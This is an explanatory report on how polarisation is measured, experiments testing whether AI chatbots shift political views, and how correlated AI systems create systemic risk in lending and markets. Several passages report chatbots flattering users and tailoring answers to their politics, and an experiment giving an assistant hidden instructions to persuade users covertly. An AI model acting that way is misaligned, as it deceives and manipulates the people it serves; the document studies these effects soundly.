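The two groups are completely separated in the middle row, but in the last row the difference may just be that some people follow a lot of politics and others follow none. A high score is therefore evidence of political separation only if the researchers also show that people on opposite sides see different accounts.

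### Measuring polarisation from text

Surveys are slow and expensive, so many researchers estimate polarisation from social media posts. A stance classifier is a program that labels whether a text supports or opposes something, such as a tax. Researchers can apply it to posts by many authors, then calculate the variance of the authors' positions or the difference between parties. A toxicity classifier estimates whether readers would find a text rude or abusive, and researchers sometimes use its scores as a measure of affective polarisation. The invented comments below show why that is risky.

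| Comment | Stance on the tax | Toxic wording? | Hostile to the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This tax is bloody stupid." | Against | Yes | No |
| "I oppose it, but its supporters mean well." | Against | No | No |
| "Supporters of this tax are scum." | Against | Yes | Yes |
| "Sadly, those who support this tax have never cared about honest people." | Against | No | Yes |

A toxicity score would flag the swearing about the tax and miss the polite contempt in the last comment. If people began using AI writing assistants to tidy up their posts, toxicity scores could fall across a platform while hostility stayed the same.

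Build Up tries to measure hostility directly. Local peacebuilding experts label posts that contain negative stereotypes, dehumanising language, vilification or calls for violence against a group, and their labels train a classifier to find more. The experts then check how often other users challenge such posts, because if few do, hostility may have become normal. Build Up adds the scores from these two measures to the network score to get a platform's "polarisation footprint". Unless the three scores have comparable scales, the one that varies most will largely determine how platforms rank, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

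Changes in a classifier's accuracy can also look like changes in opinion. Suppose 80% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's favour a policy, a difference of 60 percentage points. A stance classifier that is right 80% of the time for both stances will report 68% and 32%, a difference of 36 points. If posts later become easier to classify, perhaps because AI assistants have made them clearer, and accuracy rises to 90%, the reported difference will grow to 48 points without anyone changing their mind. Researchers can detect the change in accuracy by having people label a fresh sample from each period.

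Even perfect labels describe posts rather than the population, because most people rarely post about politics and a few prolific users can write much of what appears. Counting each author once reduces their influence, but only a survey can reach people who never post.

### Choosing a measure

There are so many measures of polarisation that a researcher who tries them all may find one that moves in the expected direction by chance. Vanagt therefore warns against choosing measures after seeing the results. Researchers should instead choose them based on the question they are studying.

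| Question | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Are opinions on an issue moving apart? | Variance, published with the share giving each answer | Whether the wording and answer scale stayed the same |
| Are people forming opposing camps? | Esteban-Ray index | Whether the answer categories match, and how many people are in the middle |
| Do opinions on different issues go together? | Correlations between issues, or Cronbach's alpha | Whether the set of questions stayed the same |
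| Do opinions follow party lines? | Share of variance explained by party | Whether people changed their opinions or their party |
| Do people dislike the other side more? | Rating of the other side, with the rating of one's own side shown separately | Whether the question concerns politicians or voters |
| How divided are people's feelings about several parties? | Wagner's index | Whether the result holds with fixed vote shares |
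| Would people avoid opponents in private life? | Social distance questions | Whether the question brings an extreme stereotype to mind |
| Do people on opposite sides see different sources? | Total correlation between the accounts people see | Whether the groups differ in politics or only in how much they follow |
| Are online posts becoming more hostile to opponents? | Human labels of hostility towards groups, extended by a classifier | Whether the classifier is equally accurate in each period |

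## Testing whether AI outputs polarise people

A survey can show that a country has become more polarised, but not whether AI systems contributed. To find that out, researchers need to know what the systems output about politics and how those outputs change people's views and feelings. Most published tests of "political bias" cover only the outputs.

### Slant in the outputs

The simplest test is to give a chatbot a political quiz written for people. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the 62-statement Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They told each chatbot to choose one of the listed answers and repeated the instruction up to five times if it refused. On the Political Compass, Grok had moved clearly to the right since an earlier study, but Pew's quiz placed it on the left, as an "establishment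 liberal". Arya, which the social media company Gab designed to be conservative, gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers asked each one three times.

Forcing a choice causes part of this instability. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models' answers changed when the statement or the instruction to choose was reworded, and when the models could answer freely. A chatbot that normally sets out both sides must give an answer that few users would ever see. In the Brookings test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option but added that the choice was arbitrary. Quiz scores are therefore weak evidence of slant in ordinary replies.

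Paired prompts come closer to ordinary use. The tester makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy, and compares the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. A model scores well on even-handedness if it answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

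Because Anthropic was using its own model to grade its products, it also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But if each grader passed about nine pairs in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

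OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, which raise each of 100 topics in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. Charged prompts produced the most bias, especially the liberal ones.

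OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies in real use show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because most replies are not about politics. If one reply in 100 were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

These tests depend on an AI grader's judgement of what is biased. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, instead had about 10,000 Americans rate replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Because both parties agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance, although readers can perceive a slant in an accurate answer.

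A chatbot whose answers are balanced on average can still slant them towards each user's own side. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested for this just before the November 2026 midterm elections by having 160 Americans ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. Each person asked the questions twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off, which showed how much the answers varied by chance. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. These results are preliminary.

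*AI Pandering* (2026) found a similar shift when simulated users with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all 21 models in another study adapted their answers to the user's leaning. A paired-prompt test can miss this problem because a model that flatters Democrats and Republicans equally counts as even-handed.

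None of these tests measures an effect on anyone. Readers may ignore a slanted answer, distrust it or already agree with it.

### Persuading, moderating and warming

A chatbot can change people's political views without changing how polarised they are. In this invented example, two parties of equal size hold opposing views on a scale from −3 to +3, and people rate supporters of the other party from 0 to 100.

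| | Party A's average view | Party B's average view | Distance | Rating of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2 | +2 | 4 | 30 |
| Chatbot persuades everyone towards B's view | −1.5 | +2.5 | 4 | 30 |
| Chatbot moderates everyone | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Chatbot flatters everyone | −2.5 | +2.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Chatbot warms people to their opponents | −2 | +2 | 4 | 45 |

The best-known persuasion experiments measure movement towards one view. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Both shifts brought voters closer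 to the other side. If each chatbot had talked only to its own candidate's supporters and strengthened their support, the two sides would have moved further apart.

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people in Britain agreed with political statements after talking to a chatbot. In follow-ups a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Chatbots may not be more persuasive than other media, however. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people on three issues, in which chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

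### Experiments on polarisation

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a chatbot that tried to moderate people's political views. The first trial, in December 2024, recruited 811 Americans whose views on aid to Ukraine were not at the midpoint of a seven-point scale. They chatted for six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that either argued for the midpoint or discussed the subject without trying to change their minds. The moderating version brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the other did, and reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives from 1.86 points to 1.58. A significant effect remained a month later. People reported understanding their opponents better, but they felt no warmer towards them.

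The comparison chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so it wasn't quite neutral. It could have hardened some people's views and made the moderating chatbot's effect look larger than it was, although the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change among the people who used it.

Walter's second trial, with 838 people in August 2025, was about immigration. It compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a bonus, and with a page of arguments. On average, people in all three groups moved towards the midpoint, with no significant difference between the groups. The groups also gave similar amounts of money to someone with opposing views.

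Every group received some form of persuasion, so the trial can't show how much people would have moved without it. Walter excluded people who started at the midpoint, which can make views appear to moderate. Someone who wavers between 4 (the midpoint) and 5 enters the trial only if they first answer 5, and may answer 4 the next time without having been persuaded.

A chatbot can moderate people's views while making them like their opponents less. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total, in which GPT-4o-mini argued against each person's most extreme view. One version was blunt, while a "listening" version acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. Compared with a chat about firefighters, the two versions moderated views by almost the same amount (0.28 and 0.27 SD).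 But the listening version also made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 SD on a feeling thermometer. Warmth was 0.55 SD higher after the listening version than after the blunt one, which implies that the blunt version made people colder. They measured these effects only straight after the chat.

The opposite combination is also possible. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues' *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4.1 about an issue. The chatbot posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The thermometer gap between the parties was 47.5 points before the chats. The table shows how it changed relative to the group whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion.

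| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Own party | Comparison group | −3.1 points |
| Other party | −5.3 points | −3.0 points |

People's positions did not change significantly. An opponent who agreed with them made them warmer towards the other party, but an ally who disagreed mainly made them colder towards their own party. When Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, an opponent who disagreed no longer had an effect. Among the 1,627 participants who took another survey at least four weeks later, none of the differences in the thermometer gap remained.

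Warmer feelings don't guarantee stronger support for democracy either. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in which 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, either with an AI or in an essay. They did this in two sessions 14 days apart. Arguing for their own view with an AI that replied reduced the gap in how people regarded the two political sides, but it lowered their support for democratic norms by 0.35 standard deviations compared with writing an essay. Only 58 people in the whole study wrote essays.

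The results for flattering chatbots are more worrying. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief chats with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chats with a disagreeable one did the reverse. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased. Experiments that assign people a chatbot that argues with them may therefore be testing a product few would choose.

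### Political discussion after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for changes on Reddit after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from the forum r/politics. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its words and phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. To allow for seasonal patterns, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, a method called difference-in-differences:

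effect = (after − before in 2022–23) − (after − before in 2021–22)

Comments by liberal-leaning authors became more liberal and those by conservative-leaning authors more conservative, each by 0.003. This shift is a tiny part of the scale, but scores are so tightly bunched that, according to Wang and colleagues, it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Toxicity and hostility both fell slightly.

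The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, discussion would have changed by the same amount in both years. But the 2022 midterm elections took place three weeks before the release, and there were none in 2021. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates, including one three weeks early, and found no similar polarisation. This makes the elections a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other events that winter. Writing style may also affect the slant score. AI-assisted comments tend to be longer, so they may contain more phrases from congressional speeches and appear more partisan even if the commenter's position is the same.

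The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker still. Wang and colleagues found that AI-assisted replies tended to echo the post they answered, which could explain both results. But they counted a comment as AI-assisted if a detector ranked it among the 30% least likely to be human, so 30% of comments would get this label even if nobody used AI. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though ChatGPT did not exist for three quarters of the period studied. Wang and colleagues also warn that changes in text don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

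### Experiments in ordinary use

Field experiments can randomly assign people to different conditions while they use a platform as they normally would. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one run on X without the company's help. For ten days before the 2024 US election, 1,256 people used X with a browser extension that could reorder their feed. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. The extension showed some people more of these posts and others fewer, while control groups kept their usual feed.

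Seeing fewer of the posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point feeling thermometer, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder. Everyone kept their own account and contacts, so the difference came from the ranking. The experiment shows that changing a feed can change how people feel about the other party, but finding out whether X's own algorithm has made them more hostile would require a comparison with a feed that doesn't use it.

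For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant that 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the assistant without these instructions, and at the end some of them had one chat with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

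Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36 SD. The covert assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the group, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create chances to discuss it. Politics is also rare in chats with commercial assistants. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts it at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude.

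Rarity explains only part of the small effect. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected opinion only through those arguments, the average effect on people who received them because of the instructions was:

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 SD

This is still less than a fifth of the open chat's effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained conversation.

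The trial is good evidence that covert persuasion is difficult, but it didn't test whether assistants polarise people. The assistant argued against each user's existing view, so success would have brought supporters and opponents of basic income closer together. An assistant that agreed with everyone would push the two groups apart, and users might be less likely to notice. In this trial, people who used the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

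### What a longer trial would need

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot chosen by the researchers. In everyday life, people choose the assistant and the subject, and can leave when they like, so the experiments may overstate how often people will listen to opposing arguments. The trials were also short, and may miss the effects of using an assistant that agrees with someone for years. Small effects could accumulate or fade between conversations. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear growth in effects over eight weeks, but that is too short a period to show what would happen over several years.

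A more informative trial would randomly assign consenting users of a real assistant to versions that differ in one feature, such as memory or how readily the assistant agrees with them. Users could discuss anything, and the trial would last at least a year. Independent researchers would survey all participants before, during and after the trial, including those who stopped using the assistant, and would measure their political positions separately from their feelings about each party. The trial would also need a group without an assistant to test whether having one affects polarisation at all.

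Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would require about 17,400 people per group. If people's answers before the trial and at its end had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce this to about 6,300. The trial would have to recruit more than this because some people would drop out. It could still miss effects that spread through society, because people in every group would talk to friends and read posts influenced by other people's assistants.

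## Measuring systemic instability

Systemic instability is harm caused by the combined actions of many AI systems, such as those acting on the same market or the same applicants. Testing each system alone does not reveal it. A trading program that sells a falling stock may be protecting its owner sensibly, but if thousands of programs sell the same stock within a few minutes, they can turn a small fall into a crash.

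A measure can describe exposure (whether a shock could spread) or realised instability (whether one did). If most banks rely on one AI supplier, they are exposed even in years when that supplier never fails, so a year without instability is weak evidence of safety. A crash does not by itself show that AI was responsible, since markets crashed long before anyone used it.

### Correlated failure

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same 0.1% of those applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use one shared model, all three reject the same 10%. Each lender's error rate is 10% either way, so an audit of any one lender would miss the difference.

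Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this overlap:

homogenisation ratio = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

A ratio of 1 means the systems fail the same people as often as independent systems would. The three lenders with a shared model have a ratio of 0.1 / 0.001, or 100. But the highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates. If each lender wrongly rejected half of its applicants, complete overlap would give a ratio of only 0.5 / 0.125, or 4, although far more people would have nowhere to borrow. The share of people whom every system fails should therefore appear next to the ratio.

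For two systems, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write joint failure in terms of the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between the errors, ρ:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5%, they both fail on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the second system errs only where the first does. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives a joint failure rate of about 2.5%, five times the independent rate.

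### What counts as independent?

Systems can fail on the same cases without sharing anything, because some cases are harder than others. In this invented example, three unconnected lenders all struggle to assess people with little credit history.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Each lender's error rate | All three err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little credit history | 20% | 42% | 7.4% |
| Long credit history | 80% | 2% | 0.0008% |
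| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 1.5% |

Within each group, the lenders' errors are independent. But the ratio for all applicants is about 15, because 1.5% of them cannot borrow from any lender, compared with the 0.1% calculated by the formula. That ratio is suitable for measuring how many people every lender fails, but a test of whether a shared model is to blame should compare equally difficult cases, which would give a ratio of 1.

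Bommasani and colleagues addressed this experimentally. They trained models for related prediction tasks either on the same people's records or on separate records from the same source. Models with the same training data generally failed the same people more often, although error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared pre-trained model. The overlap in failures was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages can miss people whom every system fails.

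Multiple-choice tests raise the same issue. If each question has three wrong options, two models that both err at random will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. But if both models, when wrong, choose the same position on the list 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, their wrong answers will match 44% of the time by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that preserves each model's answering tendencies. It still found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared errors, but the test had only 46 questions.

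### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if errors were random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Accurate models may agree more partly because they err mostly on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer.

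Shared errors limit what a firm can gain by consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

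Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false statement in 8.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% for models from the same family. With another type of classifier, the rate at which both accepted the same false statement rose slightly.

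Measuring shared error usually requires the right answers, which a firm often doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues get round this by using pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share an error in at least 6% of pairs. The true figure may be higher, because this method doesn't count pairs where both models accept only the false statement.

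### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that it can leave firms worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In an invented example of this, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is strong, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, and each firm's manager does so 50% of the time. Otherwise, the strong applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

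| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But once both have switched, each firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant falls from 40.6% to 40.0%. When the algorithm misses the strong applicant, both firms do, whereas a second manager might have noticed the mistake.

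The loss is small here and may be small more generally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

The effect on applicants is more disputed. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank real CVs for the same job and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms ranking at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter and 75% would get none. Some of the 20% may have been rejected because they were unsuitable.

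Kim and colleagues then limited each firm to one hire, with 60 applicants for 30 jobs. The applicants who found jobs did best when all firms used the same model, because the favoured ones received several offers and could choose. Thirty people went without a job whichever models the firms used. This supports the doubts in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) about whether monoculture makes it more likely that every employer will reject a person. But researchers would have to follow applicants over several rounds of hiring to measure whether the same people lose out every time, which a shared model makes more likely.

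### Supplier concentration in finance

Financial regulators have done the most to develop measures of systemic risk, and many now want to know how much firms depend on the same AI suppliers. The usual measure is the combined market share of the largest few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, cites UK surveys on this in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The top three suppliers of AI models accounted for 18% of the suppliers that financial firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024.

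If the three largest suppliers have a combined market share of 44%, one could have 40% and the other two 2% each, or they could have 16%, 14% and 14%. The failure of the largest supplier would do far more damage in the first case. Economists often measure this difference with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If all the other suppliers are tiny, the index is about 0.16 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

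Neither measure shows how much the services matter. UK firms rated only about 16% of their AI uses from outside suppliers as highly material. Counting suppliers can also hide shared dependencies, because two banks with different model suppliers may rely on the same cloud provider. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

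To measure exposure, the FSB recommends registers of critical AI services and counts of how many depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones. It also suggests counting the financial firms that use each popular pre-trained model. The FSB reports that direct indicators of correlated behaviour in markets, such as measures of how AI models interact, "are not currently available". It also found little empirical evidence so far that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes. That may reflect a lack of data, since only a few of the authorities it surveyed collect information on such correlations, and none collects AI monitoring data more than once a year.

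Patent applications are a poor proxy for how much AI banks use, because banks can buy AI without inventing any. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used patent applications to track AI in algorithmic trading in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) shows that AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks had levelled off over the previous three years, yet a US government survey found lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025.

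Central banks have become more concerned since then. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes simulations that focus on whether agents would herd, or trade in the same direction, during a sell-off. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports European Central Bank research which found that shared AI technology can expose firms to common risks even when they use it for different tasks. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed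 Bank Runs* (2026).

### Herding and tail losses

A common measure of herding comes from the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny:

herding = |share of traders buying this stock − average share buying across all stocks| − gap expected by chance

Suppose ten AI agents trade a stock and nine of them buy, while across all stocks half of traders buy. The gap between the two shares is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Ten independent traders would produce an average gap of 0.12 by chance, and subtracting this gives a herding score of 0.28. Researchers normally average the score over many stocks and periods.

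The score doesn't show whether agents copied one another, shared a model or reacted separately to the same good news. It can also miss a general sell-off. If 90% of agents sell each stock, the share buying each one equals the average across stocks, so the score is about zero. Regulators worried about a crash should also track how closely agents move together in their total buying and selling.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that applied this measure to agents in live markets, though such agents are no longer rare. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

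Other measures concern losses. Value at risk is the loss that a firm exceeds only on its worst days, such as the worst 5%. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended it to ask how much worse the whole system's losses are when one firm is in distress. They called the measure CoVaR, for conditional value at risk, a name that some people use for a different statistic. The change in CoVaR is:

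ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the firm is in distress − system's value at risk on the firm's typical days

In this invented example, banks A and B have the same value at risk of their own.

| System's value at risk (5%) | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| When the bank is in distress | 6% | 2.5% |
| On the bank's typical days | 2% | 2% |
| ΔCoVaR | 4 points | 0.5 points |

The banks seem equally risky when looked at separately, but bank A's bad days coincide with much larger losses for everyone. The same shock may hit both the bank and the system, so this doesn't show that bank A causes those losses.

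In principle, a regulator could treat all the firms that use one AI model as a single firm and calculate their ΔCoVaR, but the estimate would depend on very few days of data. Eight years of trading is about 2,000 days. If distress means the worst 5% of days, that leaves 100, and the worst 5% of those is five days. If the firms adopted the model only a year ago, there would be less than one such day.

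### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers can create as many bad days as they like in a simulated market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between the price and the asset's true value did not explain. If this part has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then for N agents:

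variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimated that the variance is 0.021 for a single model and cannot fall below 0.010, however many models are used. With 100 independent agents, the variance would be 0.0002.

They also found that more capable models had more strongly correlated behaviour, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. But the seven models formed only 21 pairs, and each model appeared in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide.

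Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents, all running the same model. Prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI agents rose. When every trader was an AI agent, the average gap between the price and the true value ranged from about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

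The result reversed when every agent received the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents in the market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. In the market of Sonnet agents, 42% of trades pushed the price towards the true value. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they follow instructions. The experiment shows how much damage a shared error can do, but not how often agents would all believe the same false report.

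Wang and Saxena found that agents can deepen a crash without any false information. They asked three models what each would do with 300 shares after various price changes. DeepSeek-v4-flash often sold after a large fall if its position was losing money. Gemini-3.5-flash sometimes sold and sometimes bought, and GPT-5.6-luna did not trade on price changes alone. The researchers then simulated an hour of trading with hundreds of agents that followed these patterns, alongside traders who bought whenever the price fell below the true value. The table shows the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents.

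| Shock | No agents | GPT-5.6-luna | Gemini-3.5-flash | DeepSeek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Someone sells 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The number of agents mattered as much as the model. After the smaller shock, the price fell by at least 5% in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. The 94% figure is uncertain because the researchers had only nine answers from the model for each market situation, and it ranged from 40% to 100% when they resampled those answers. The simulated market was about as thin as the market for a rarely traded stock, so the market for a large company's shares could absorb trades from many more agents.

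A safeguard that makes sense for one agent can be dangerous for a population. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss, a standing order to sell after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of selling triggered the next. When agents had to stop trading after the same loss instead of selling, they did not deepen the larger crash. The stop-loss could easily have looked better in a test that measured only one agent's losses.

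Comparisons between AI agents and people give mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than human participants and relied mostly on their own information. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settled less well at the level where supply meets demand in markets of AI agents than in markets of people. The agents of Ross and colleagues beat random traders, but that is a much easier test than a comparison with people.

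### Can anyone validate a crisis indicator?

Crises are so rare that researchers can seldom check whether an indicator predicts them. Suppose a crisis occurs about once every 25 years and a useless indicator gives a warning at random in one year out of ten. It has a 10% chance of warning of the next crisis and a 1% chance of warning of both the next two. A regulator who wanted to rule out luck at the usual 5% level would need two successes in a row, which would take about 50 years. By then, the AI models and the firms using them would have changed many times.

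Regulators can instead run stress tests, which estimate what would happen to firms under a specified shock. A test might assume that a major AI supplier is offline for three days, or that a popular model overvalues the same type of loan at every bank that uses it. This can show, before a crisis, which firms would run short of money. But the people who design the test choose the shock and often have to assume how firms will react, so a system can pass the test and later fail in a way nobody considered.

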